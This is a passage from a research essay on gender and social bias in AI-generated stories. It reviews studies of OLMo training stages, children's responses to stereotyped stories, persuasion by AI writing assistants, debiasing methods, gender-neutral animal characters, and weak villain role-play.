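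A woman created the artificial human in 10% of the human stories and 25% of the generated ones. (The separate counts, 2 of 40 for GPT-3.5 and 21 of 40 for GPT-4, give 29%.) Same-sex relationships appeared in 7.3% of the human stories and 12.5% of the generated ones, all by GPT-4. The human stories were slightly less traditional on one measure, with a male artificial human in 26.8% of them and 22.5% of the generated ones. They were also far more varied. The crowdworkers wrote about grief, loneliness and violence, while the models usually put a brilliant scientist in a futuristic city and ended with a moral about love.

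In older literature, the creator is almost always a man and the creation a woman. GPT-4 therefore didn't simply copy or exaggerate this pattern, at least in who creates whom. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because OpenAI had put a lot of work into correcting its newer models' values. But the two sets of stories were written four years apart, and 80 AI stories is a small sample, particularly since the models wrote many of them in the same browser window.

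The clearest apparent reversal involves jobs. In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) asked GPT-3.5 for around 30 stories about a day in the life of someone in each of 66 occupations. People associate half of these occupations with women and half with men. Women were the main characters in 66% of the stories and in 97% of those about doctors. Most astronauts, lawyers, dentists and research scientists were also women. Butchers, carpenters and computer programmers were still mostly men, and nearly every occupation that people associate with women had only female characters.

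One model thus seems to have reversed the stereotype for prestigious jobs and amplified it for many others. Spillner hypothesises that the people who gave feedback during post-training may have corrected the cases they had heard about, since the doctor and the nurse are the standard example of gender bias in language models. Spillner adds that short stories published online might themselves favour female doctors. The human ratings of the jobs also date from 2003, so some of the gap may reflect changes in society. *More of the Same* (2025) similarly suggests that companies may have intervened in other recent models, which no longer follow the older pattern of men in male-dominated jobs.

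Any such correction hasn't spread to every kind of story, since the children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues generated leaned strongly male. In the animal stories that Finkley and colleagues collected from models, male characters outnumbered female ones by almost 19 to 1, according to ScienceAlert's *Virtually Absent*. Human answers to a similar prompt had about three masculine characters for every feminine one. Raising the human odds to the power 2.7 would produce the generated ratio. The captains would need about the same amount of sharpening to go from 60% men to 75%, so sharpening isn't an implausible cause, but it doesn't explain why the models also left most animals without a gender.

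### One model before and after post-training

Researchers can better tell where a bias comes from when a developer publishes the training data and a copy of the model from each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models, which are much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined the pretraining data of the first OLMo model. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words in sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations had more female words than male ones. They then used the base model and two later versions to generate more than three million short texts about people in these occupations. Their bias score is how far an occupation's gender split is from even, so a score of 25 percentage points means 75% of one gender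 and 25% of the other.

| | Average distance from an even split | Overall direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining text | 25 points | Towards men |
| Base model | 35 points | Towards men |
| After example answers | 21 points | Mixed |
| After preference training | 25 points | Towards women in most occupations |

The finished model has the same bias score as the pretraining text, but its bias mostly runs in the opposite direction. An audit that reported only the size of the bias would suggest that the model had copied its training data, even though post-training had reversed much of the skew.

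The base model's output followed the pretraining text closely from one occupation to the next, which is good evidence that copying occurs. The evidence that the base model amplified the skew is weaker, because Thaler and colleagues counted gender differently in the two cases. They counted every gendered word in the pretraining text, but in the output they kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. Suppose each text mentions two people and each person has a 70% chance of being male. Then 49% of texts are all male and 9% are all female, so after the mixed texts are discarded, 84% of the rest are male. A model that copied perfectly could therefore appear to amplify the skew.

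The preference training data may explain the reversal. Both the accepted and the rejected answers leaned male, but the accepted ones leaned less, with an average imbalance of 12.8% compared with 20.4%. Preference training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, so it can favour women even when most characters in both sets are men. Thaler and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it by retraining the model on data without this difference.

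*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) examined short narratives that four versions of OLMo 3 wrote about people in 15 occupations. This time even the base model made women more common than they are in the American workforce, for nearly all of the 84 occupations considered. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after final training on tasks with checkable answers. The ranges of uncertainty for these three later versions overlap a lot, so the rise from the base model is much more certain than the rise from one later stage to the next.

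An odds ratio of 3.14 would take an occupation from 50% women to 76%, or from 10% to 26%. Post-training therefore raises the share of women in every occupation without removing the differences between occupations. Carpenters and mechanics were still mostly men, and secretaries and nurses mostly women. Bias also persisted in tests of other models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations above 0.98 between the gender biases of base models and their post-trained versions, although post-training reduced the biases somewhat. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested whether models associate places with men or women. The base version of Llama 3 8B favoured men for every place, and post-training shifted some places towards women.

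Gadhia and colleagues couldn't trace the shift to the example answers. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in that data, and mentions of the 15 occupations leaned male. The researchers gave the base model the opening of a first-person description to continue, but told the later versions to write a narrative about a person. Thaler and colleagues also had to change the type of prompt, so in both studies some of the apparent effect of post-training may come from the change in prompt.

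It is also unclear why the first OLMo base model leaned towards men and the later one towards women. The difference may come from the studies' prompts and occupations, which were not the same. Newer collections of web text may also include stories by earlier chatbots, in which most doctors and lawyers are women. In that case a base model could learn a reversal that began in another company's post-training, so its bias might not come only from human stories.

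Gadhia and colleagues also found what looks like a new skew. When the request stated the character's gender, the base model's narratives about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men. Post-training made the narratives about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, so men ended up with the greater variety. Counting characters would not reveal this. The rise in variety is the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found for poems, which is another reason to doubt that post-training affects every kind of writing in the same way.

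A study of harmless preferences suggests how inherited and acquired habits might differ. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and called a model biased on a question if it gave one answer in more than 65% of 30 attempts. For OLMo 3, the share of biased questions rose from 17.8% in the base model to 51.5% after all post-training. Most of the added biases disappeared when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting. The share of questions with biases that survived this change rose only from 9.8% to 12.6%. These persistent answers were much more likely to match the base model's favourite.

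Vo and colleagues didn't study social stereotypes. But if stereotypes follow the same pattern as butterflies, those that persist when the request is reworded would tend to come from pretraining, while a story that changes completely after a small rewording would more often reflect post-training. Auditors could test this by asking for the same kind of story in many ways.

### Changing the training stories

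Comparing a model's training stages shows when a bias changes, but not which texts caused it. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same texts, but with the characters' genders or roles changed in one copy's stories, and compare what they write.

*Rewriting History* (2025) tests part of this design. It finds training documents that mention a profession for which a model shows bias, and replaces the stereotypical pronouns with the opposite ones. It measures the effect with sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, such as one where a developer argues with a designer "because she did not like the design". This tests how a model understands a sentence, but a model could learn that a developer may be "she" and still make most developers men in its stories.

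*Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (2023) also used altered stories as training data, but again for understanding. Researchers swapped the genders in a set of fairy tales and trained models on both versions, which improved the models' answers to questions about the tales. They also had a model write new tales, this time putting the swapped tales in the prompt instead of training on them. The tales it based on them put more emphasis on character than on looks. This shows that a story in the prompt affects the next one the model writes, which is useful to a parent or teacher but is little evidence of how the millions of stories in a pretraining collection affect a model.

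*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) provides stronger causal evidence about the stages of training, but for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those people make. The researchers swapped the finetuning data between pretrained models. Afterwards, models that shared the same pretraining had more similar patterns of error than models that shared the same finetuning data. The same swap with story generators could show whether the timid heroines come from pretraining or finetuning.

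Few researchers can run such tests on stories. In *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) surveyed work that draws on theories of narrative. They found that studies of story generation rely almost entirely on prompts, and they list the effect of pretraining on narrative as a subject for future work. Huang, Brahman and colleagues knew which stories their version of GPT-2 had learned from but didn't alter those stories to see the effect. The search inside Llama 3.2 3B didn't find a cause either.

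Researchers often state the connection anyway. Escouflaire, for example, writes that language models' output reflects their training data, but leaves the comparison of generated and human-written film synopses for later. The statement is a reasonable general description of how models learn, but a much less secure explanation of a particular stereotype in a particular story.

For the first OLMo model, researchers have shown that the gender balance in the base model's output about an occupation closely tracks the balance in the training text about it, and that the balance changes again by the end of post-training. Most of that text is not fiction. Researchers still have to infer that changing the training stories would change the generated ones, though it would be surprising if a large enough change had no effect. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, outsiders have to infer every step from training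 data to output, because the companies don't disclose the training data or release the base models.

So Halperin and Lukin's advice to label or remove problematic stories is plausible but untested. A developer who removes lazy builders from the training stories would still have to check the finished generator. It might have learned the stereotype from newspaper columns and jokes, or raters might have overcorrected it so that it never shows a builder resting.

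## Whether biased stories harm their readers

A developer who removes lazy builders from the training stories presumably hopes that readers will benefit. Most audits of story generators also assume that less biased stories are better for readers, but they measure only the stories. Masoudian and colleagues had people read 280 of their generated stories, but asked only whether each was coherent and showed the requested trait. Muthukumarana and colleagues call what they measure a potential restriction of the opportunities in stories, which is a separate matter from whether any child's own opportunities shrink.

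### From a story to what a reader does

A stereotype in stories changes how readers behave only if they meet it often enough and absorb the pattern, whether or not they notice it. The pattern must then change what they believe about others or themselves, and that belief must change what they do, such as which hobbies a child tries or whom the child lets into a game.

The effect of stories can shrink at each step, from story to belief and from belief to conduct. Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ on a scale. Suppose stories strengthen a belief by 0.3 standard deviations. A random person who heard them would then hold the belief more strongly than a random person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect. If a change of one standard deviation in belief changes conduct by 0.2 standard deviations,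 the stories change conduct by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations, and the equivalent figure for conduct is about 52%. Nobody would see that difference in one child, though it could matter across millions of families.

There is very little evidence on how often children hear AI-generated stories, and surveys of families group stories with other uses of AI.

### Children and stories people wrote

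The most informative experiment on beliefs used human-written stories. In *Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children’s implicit gender stereotypes* (2022), Block, Gonzalez and colleagues tested 336 children aged 6 to 11 at a science centre. Each child heard two short stories. In the stereotyped version, boys liked maths and girls liked reading, and they grew up to have matching jobs. Another version swapped the genders, and a control version was about swimming and tennis.

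The children then sorted pictures and words using two buttons. In one round, pictures of boys shared a button with words about maths, and in another, pictures of girls did. Children who sort faster when boys and maths share a button associate the two automatically. On a scale where zero means no association, the average score was 0.20 after the stereotyped stories, 0.10 after the control stories and 0.02 after the swapped ones.

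The association was 0.49 standard deviations stronger in children given the stereotyped stories than in those given the swapped versions. It was also 0.30 stronger than in the control group, but this comparison is less certain because the researchers tested the control group a few months later instead of assigning children to it at random. The effect was clear only among the younger children, up to almost nine, although the difference between the age groups was not statistically significant.

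An automatic association isn't a considered belief, so a child who associates maths with boys may still say that girls are good at it. The stories also didn't significantly change how closely children associated maths with themselves, but the study was too small to show whether they had an effect. Among girls, the correlation between the stereotype and this self-image was about −0.15. Even if that correlation arose entirely because the stereotype affects self-image, a change of 0.49 in the stereotype would change self-image by only about 0.07. Detecting that reliably would take roughly 3,000 girls in each group, and the study had about 150 in total.

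Block and colleagues didn't measure how long the effect lasted. They cite research in which children's racial bias was still lower an hour after stories about admirable Black characters, and other research in which several methods of reducing adults' racial bias had stopped working after a day. The review *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* describes an early study in which preschoolers' stereotyped thinking fell at first, but the reduction was gone a week later. In *Boys and girls can play* (Segura-Nebot, de Lemus and colleagues, 2025), young children heard counter-stereotyped stories and discussed them, and the effects lasted at least two weeks. The younger children also excluded each other from play because of gender less often. The discussion may have caused much of the effect, though.

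Most of these experiments test a remedy. A story about a girl who loves maths may weaken a stereotype even if an ordinary stereotyped story doesn't strengthen one, since children may have heard the stereotype so often that repeating it adds nothing. Block and colleagues describe an experiment in which six-year-old girls coloured in pictures. A picture of a girl succeeding at maths weakened the stereotype, but one of a girl failing didn't strengthen it. The increase in stereotyping after Block and colleagues' own stereotyped stories is therefore important, and another team should repeat their experiment with a properly randomised control group.

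In *Counter-Stereotypical Priming*, a thesis on Dutch children aged 7 to 10, girls who had heard counter-stereotyped stories chose boxing over gymnastics more often than girls who had heard neutral ones. The stories had no significant effect on boys, or on the children's wider views about which sport suits whom. The study assigned whole classes to a type of story, so differences between the classes may explain some of the result. Children can also act on what they think others expect. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) note that children think their peers prefer toys that fit gender stereotypes, and that this can keep them from exploring other toys.

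### What meta-analyses add

There is much more research on adults and on other media. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experiments on film, television and radio stories, with 24,380 participants. Stories moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21, compared with no message or an unrelated one. The effects were about as large after a delay as immediately, but smaller in everyday settings than in laboratories and online. Stories made mainly to entertain had effects similar to those of stories made to persuade, which matters here because bedtime stories aren't usually written to persuade.

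The evidence on written stories is mixed. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* reports a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and matching beliefs, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, and the medium made no difference. It had only five studies on behaviour. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, which covers 25 studies and 9,330 people, found an overall correlation of 0.063 and no significant effect for printed stories. A bedtime story a parent reads aloud doesn't fit clearly into either the print or the audio category.

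These figures probably overstate the effect of an incidental stereotype. Researchers looked for changes that matched a story's message, which is central in a story about HIV stigma. Mira's cooking, by contrast, is in the background of the flood story.

### AI text in general

Experiments on AI text mostly concern political opinions. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions moved nearly half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

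This study also has the best evidence on whether people notice the bias. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its influence.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues replayed 19 people's writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking, then analysed 1,291 other sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out their own ideas, so they judged and developed the AI's ideas instead. They still felt in control because they could edit anything. A child who makes up a story with a chatbot could have the same experience, which would make co-writing a story more influential than listening to one.

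In both studies, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and neither study shows whether the changes in opinion lasted for weeks. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that readers thought people who wrote with AI were more opinionated, more competent and from more privileged groups. AI writing was also more persuasive when it misrepresented the writer more. The study shows that readers can miss a distortion, but it used political paragraphs, so it isn't evidence about fiction.

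### AI characters and AI stories

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that are closer to reading about characters in generated stories. The researchers showed 782 adults photographs of strangers and asked which traits fitted each face. People already tended to choose stereotyped traits. In two of the four experiments, GPT-3.5 then supplied a description of about 30 words for each new face, using traits the researchers had picked. Stereotyped descriptions made people's choices more stereotyped, and counter-stereotyped ones reversed the bias. Neutral descriptions removed the existing bias in one experiment but not in the other, so leaving stereotypes out may not be enough to weaken them.

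However, the description stayed on the screen while people chose, and the traits it was based on were among the options, so people may have just followed the program's advice. The experiments don't show that anyone judged the next stranger differently without a description. There is some evidence that pictures affect later judgments in this way. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people who had seen very attractive AI-generated faces gave lower ratings to the real job candidates they saw next.

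Experiments with complete AI stories have tested other kinds of influence. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people co-write stories about how a policy problem would affect their own lives. The problem was a cut in science funding in one experiment (1,007 people) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894 people). Compared with reading an expert's story, co-writing made the problems feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but it moved policy opinions by only 0.16 on science funding and by 0.54 on satellites. In the science experiment, opinions moved mainly among people who knew little about the subject. Gender is among the subjects most familiar to adults, so their views on it may be hard to shift, while a four-year-old is still learning what people expect of girls and boys.

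Readers' feelings can also change without their behavior changing. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that American parents felt more empathy for people living in 2050 after reading AI-written letters from that year, but their support for climate policy and their donations didn't detectably change.

None of these experiments gave children ordinary bedtime stories from a chatbot and then measured their beliefs about girls, boys or foreigners. The claim that generated stories teach children stereotypes is therefore an inference from human-written stories and other AI text. The inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect is unknown.

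### Harms that need no change in belief

A story may also do harm without changing anyone's beliefs. A comic that makes the truck driver a fool insults truck drivers even if no reader comes to think less of them. A girl who never finds a hero like herself misses something that other children have, whatever she concludes from it. People who take this view think readers deserve respect and a place in stories for their own sake. If they are right, an audit that finds a demeaning pattern has already found a harm, and experiments on belief can show only whether there is another.

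*Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested the two kinds of harm separately, using a made-up photo search that wrongly returned, for example, pictures of women for the word "oven". Among 600 people, seeing stereotyped mistakes produced no significant change in beliefs, attitudes or the way people labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues suspect that such effects are too gradual and spread out for one session to reveal.

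They then asked 100 people how personally harmful they found different mistakes, on a scale from 0 to 9. Women rated stereotyped mistakes about one point worse than neutral ones, while men's ratings hardly differed. The question may have encouraged complaints, but a follow-up survey of 300 people about feelings such as shame and irritation also found a difference, which was larger among women.

Hurt feelings are an imperfect guide to what developers should change. Men in the follow-up were more upset when the search associated lipstick or skirts with men, and Wang and colleagues argue that developers should give less weight to reactions that come from intolerance. People also disagree about what counts as a stereotype. Only 13 of 80 everyday objects struck more than half of the people asked as stereotypically male or female. This is a problem for audits that treat every difference between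 groups as bias. *StereoTales* (2026) offers a partial solution by asking people to rate how harmful the associations in AI stories are. Its instructions give older characters being retired as an example of a generally benign association.

A bias that shows up only in the average of many stories also insults few readers. A family can recognise a contemptuous portrait of a truck driver in one story, but can't feel insulted by a small difference in word counts that it never sees. Leaving people out of stories is different, because a child can miss out on something without noticing. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which gender-biased image search results reduced people's sense of belonging. This suggests that being left out can hurt, though the finding may not apply to stories.

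### What the sceptic can say

Readers interpret what they see, and some resist it. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), one person who looked at AI images worried that such programs would keep presenting a white man as the ideal. Warnings can sometimes help too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of 2,144 people, found that a chatbot changed fewer minds when people had heard that it was biased against their own party. Such a warning gives people a reason to resist, which a general warning about bias may not. Small children are unlikely to be that suspicious, so the argument that readers can resist bias applies better to adults.

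The sceptic also argues that one story is a small part of what a child hears. Block and colleagues' stories were entirely about who likes maths, whereas generated stories for daughters and sons differ on average by about half a word. A generated story may also replace a picture book that is itself biased. The harm a generator adds is the harm its stories do minus the harm done by whatever the child would have heard instead. This could be close to zero, or the generated story could even be a benefit if the book was worse.

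The obvious reply to the sceptic is that small effects could add up over many stories, but the total depends on how quickly each effect fades. Suppose every night's story strengthens a stereotype by 0.02 standard deviations, and a fraction p of the accumulated effect survives until the next night. The total levels off at 0.02 / (1 − p). If half survives, it never exceeds 0.04, which is negligible. If 95% survives, it reaches 0.4, almost as large as the gap that Block and colleagues found. Nobody has measured p for generated stories, so neither supporters of reducing bias nor sceptics can say whether the cumulative effect is large.

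### What would settle the question

A decisive study would randomly assign families to one of three groups for several months. The first group would get stories from the generator as the company supplies it. The second would get stories from the same generator, adjusted so that a child's gender doesn't affect the characters' roles and abilities but the plots stay equally good. The third would get human-written stories. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of the bias, and comparing the first and third would show the effect of switching from human-written stories to the unadjusted generator.

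Studies need to use the generator's ordinary output because so many experiments deliberately add a strong bias. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) provides a useful precedent because some of its participants talked to a model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. It would also be hard to justify giving children stories more stereotyped than those already on sale.

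The program would record every story, and parents would log the other books and shows. Researchers who didn't know which group a child was in would test the child before the study, at the end and six months later. They would ask what the child had noticed, whether anyone in the stories was like the child, and how that felt. They would also measure stated beliefs and automatic associations, and watch which activities and playmates the child chose. *Usability and acceptability of an educational program with counter-stereotypical female role models* (Endendijk, 2025) suggests that middle childhood is a promising age for changing stereotypes, because children are still learning about gender roles.

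The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers need about 175 children in each group. They need about 1,570 per group for an effect of 0.1, and more than 4,300 for the 0.06 in the earlier example about conduct. A study of a few hundred families could rule out a large effect but not a small one. If a study of thousands found that the two generators left children with practically the same beliefs and habits, the only remaining reasons to correct this kind of bias would be that it insults and excludes people.

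## Whether bias can be reduced without making stories poorer

Insult and exclusion are good reasons to correct a bias if the correction takes little away from readers, but weaker reasons if it makes stories duller for everyone. A developer can change the stories a model learns from, or reward some answers over others in post-training. A user can ask for a fairer story, or have the model rewrite a draft. Either can also set a target for the whole collection rather than correct individual stories.

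Researchers who test these methods usually check that the corrected text is still fluent and coherent. A loss of fluency or coherence is easy to measure but unlikely, because modern models write fluently about almost anything. A generator can stay fluent while no longer writing villains, women or most kinds of plot, and few studies measure this loss alongside the reduction in bias.

### Filtering the training stories

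A filter scores each document with a word list or a classifier, and the developer drops the ones that score badly. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a catalogue of plot points for fiction writers. An earlier team had already cut some exceptionally misogynistic and outdated sentences from the catalogue.

Cutting a few sentences by hand probably does little damage, but automatically filtering a large collection can do more. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, quality filters skew pretraining data away from a group's own writing and towards less accurate accounts by outsiders. Suppose a collection has 900 stories by villagers and 100 by pedlars, and a filter removes every story that contains an insult about pedlars. If 20% of the villagers' stories contain one, and 60% of the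 pedlars' stories do because they quote what villagers call them, the filter leaves 720 stories by villagers and 40 by pedlars. The pedlars' share of the collection falls from 10% to about 5%.

Labelling the stories would keep all 100. It helps only if whoever adds the labels can tell a quoted insult from an endorsed one.

Adding stories by and about neglected groups avoids this loss, but may not change the output much. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 overrepresented India's dominant castes and religions by more than its training data probably did. They conclude that more diverse data may not be enough. Sharpening, which makes likely outputs even more likely, shows why. If a model cubes probabilities, a group that makes up 10% of the characters in the training stories makes up only about 0.1% of those in the output. Doubling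 its share of the training characters to 20% raises its share in the output to only 1.5%.

### Rewarding better answers

Peng and colleagues made an early attempt to change a story generator after pretraining. They wanted GPT-2 to describe less "non-normative" behaviour, meaning behaviour that breaks social norms, such as murder, racist acts or rudeness. They used a classifier trained on a children's comic, *Goofus & Gallant*, in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so every sentence about them is already labelled. GPT-2 continued sentences from stories, and the training program penalised continuations that the classifier classified as norm-breaking. The program also kept the usual penalty for predicting words badly, which kept the text coherent.

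For everyday stories, the classifier was retrained on human labels because labels based on the comic suited them poorly. People judged 58% of the continuations norm-breaking before this training and 23% afterwards. The share fell from 73% to 53% for the catalogue of plots, and from 27% to 18% for science fiction. The model predicted text about as well after the training as before.

The example sentences suggest otherwise. One that Peng and colleagues list as norm-breaking is about a man who thinks he is morally superior to his family because he is wealthy, which could be the start of a good novel. One they list as acceptable is "He then makes a generous and appropriate sacrifice." They point out that stories need antagonists, and that heroes often do violent things for good ends. Because their classifier reads one sentence at a time, as they acknowledge, it would probably penalise the miller's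 speech in both pedlar stories, including the one that exposes him.

This training could even strengthen stereotypes, because many stereotypes are also norms. Mira breaks no norm by staying behind to cook while her brother rides to the mountain. A classifier that learned good behaviour from an old American comic might well rate her behaviour above that of a girl who disobeys her parents and leaves.

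More recent post-training has clearer results on stereotypes. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's own models answer the same requests for users with different first names. Another language model judged whether the difference between, say, Mary's answer and John's reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for chance, they subtracted differences in the opposite direction. Among 66 common tasks, harmful gender stereotypes were most common in open-ended ones such as writing a story. The average rate for stories was above 2% with an older version of GPT-3.5 and below 1% with every other model. Across four models, the biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

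That is a large gain, but the researchers only checked whether men and women got answers of equal quality, so the test wouldn't detect stories becoming worse for everyone. A model that gave Mary and John the same story would get a perfect score, even if the hero of every story were a man. People who ask for a story, unlike those who ask for a sum, don't want identical answers.

The evidence suggests that this kind of correction isn't the main reason generated stories are so alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) reports that generated stories were more alike than human ones across model families, sizes and kinds of post-training, based on people's judgments of which of two stories was closer to a third. Zhang and colleagues found that generated poems lost most of their variety in training that wasn't specifically about bias. Gadhia and colleagues found that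 wording in narratives about workers became more varied after post-training while the share of women rose, although the change of prompt may explain some of that.

### More women, the same descriptions

Companies seem to have changed who appears in generated text more than how the text describes people. In *More of the Same*, Mickel and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and character sketches for 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. Women outnumbered men on average in all three models' output, and even in most male-dominated jobs, though not among plumbers, carpenters, technicians and janitors.

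The researchers then looked for words that were significantly more common for one gender within the same job. These were similar to the words that set men and women apart when the prompt did state a gender. Words about care, empathy, appearance and mental health were distinctive of women in more occupations than of men. Family words, contrary to the stereotype, were more distinctive of men. Women's share of the biographies grew from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, and the difference in how the models described women and men also grew on average.

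Mickel and colleagues warn that adding women without changing the descriptions can spread stereotypes. Suppose a quarter of the women in a collection of 100 biographies are described in stereotyped ways. If the number of women rises from 40 to 70, the number described this way rises from 10 to about 18. But the number who aren't rises from 30 to about 52, so the collection as a whole may still be better. It is clearly worse only if the stereotyped share grows, or if there are so many women that the collection becomes skewed toward them.

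In some jobs, AI-generated stories now skew towards women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on stories about 106 occupations. In 35 occupations, at least 80% of the stories had female characters, while men reached that share in only 5. If developers were aiming for balance, they have overshot it. The way characters are described may also be harder to correct than the number of women and men. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) found that biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors describe men with more agency than women, and that the gaps were largest in text written by models.

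None of this shows that adding women makes stories poorer. A story about a female engineer can be as good as one about a male engineer. Stories become poorer when a developer treats the number of women as the whole problem and stops working on bias once enough engineers are women.

### Animals without a gender

Developers could also avoid gender altogether. Finkley and colleagues called their paper on animal stories *Neutrality Bites* because they think this makes things worse. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal announces where it must go, and asked for up to three more sentences. They collected 23,800 stories using seven animals, four destinations and several temperature settings. The animal had no gender in 57.2% of the stories, was masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%.

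The Pudding asked people to complete a nearly identical story, but only about a river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' 5,950 river stories.

| River stories | No gender | Masculine | Feminine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six models | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 1,327 people | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

The feminine share is about four fifths lower in the models' stories than in the human ones, while the masculine share is only about one fifth lower. The outlet recruited its respondents by email and social media and offered them a chance to win merchandise, so they may not write like people in general. Still, only a very unusual group of readers would account for a gap this large.

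Finkley and colleagues speculate that developers use neutrality as a safeguard against gender bias, and argue that neutrality hides the bias and can make it worse. They didn't test where the neutrality comes from. Someone could test this by comparing versions of OLMo 3, one of the six models, from before and after post-training.

Their figures suggest that the removal of gender explains less than half of the gap in feminine animals between human and AI stories. If the models had started with the human proportions and removed gender from animals at random until 65.6% had none, about 26% of animals would have been masculine and about 9% feminine. The actual figures are 31.6% and 2.8%.

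Only 19 of the models' 3,400 dog stories across all settings (0.6%) had a feminine dog, compared with 12.7% of the human ones. Neutrality can't have displaced the female dogs, because the models left the dog's gender out of river stories less often than people did (35.9% against 43.3%).

The more neutral models did not always have a more even gender split among the animals they gendered. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, with no gender in 85.3% of its stories, and about 22% of the animals it did gender were feminine, close to the human figure of 25%. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral, and only about 3% of its gendered animals were feminine. Mistral Medium was highly neutral, but almost all of its gendered animals were male. Its 4,200 stories had nine feminine animals, all of them cats.

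The use of gender-neutral animals seems to hide a strong male default without being its main cause. If a developer stopped a generator from writing neutral animals and changed nothing else, most of those animals would probably become male. Finkley and colleagues recommend spreading genders more evenly across characters, which would address the default. Some animals could stay neutral, as they do in stories people write.

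### Villains who fall short

Writers also complain that safety training makes characters bland. The largest test of this is *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to play 800 characters from existing fiction. A language model had sorted the characters into four moral levels of 200 each. The models got a description of the character and the scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

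| Moral level | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good characters | 3.14 |
| Egoists, who put themselves first | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

To produce these scores, a language model listed each way the performance didn't fit the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. Each score starts at 5 and loses half a point for every point of severity, with a small extra deduction for the worst lapse and a small bonus for longer dialogue. The gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains therefore amounts to roughly one extra minor lapse per performance. The gap appeared whether the prompt used the first or the third person, and letting models reason before answering didn't help.

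Among villains, models did worst with the hypocritical, deceitful and selfish ones. In one scene, a cunning queen tries to get into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the two insult and threaten each other, while GLM-4.6, a Chinese model that scored highest on villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses deceit and manipulation, so models fall back on open aggression.

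Safety training is a plausible cause of the drop, but Yi and colleagues tested only finished models, so they can't show that it was the cause. Several details fit other explanations. Most of the decline comes between flawed heroes and egoists, and very little between egoists and villains, which is odd if the training mainly targets harm. Models lost more points on loyal paragons (3.43) than on cruel villains (3.33). Yi and colleagues point to the low rankings of Claude models, which are known for strict safety training, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max had the two lowest scores for villains.

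Subtle deceit may be harder to write than kindness, because a liar's words must mean one thing to another character and something else to the reader. Without scores for human writers, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from this difficulty. The language model that did the scoring may also have a bias about how villains behave. The models tested are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Even if safety training makes villains less convincing, that loss doesn't come from reducing bias. The test measures whether a villain is convincing, not which social groups the villains come from. A developer could stop making pedlars the usual thieves and still let a thief be sly, selfish and enjoyable to read about.

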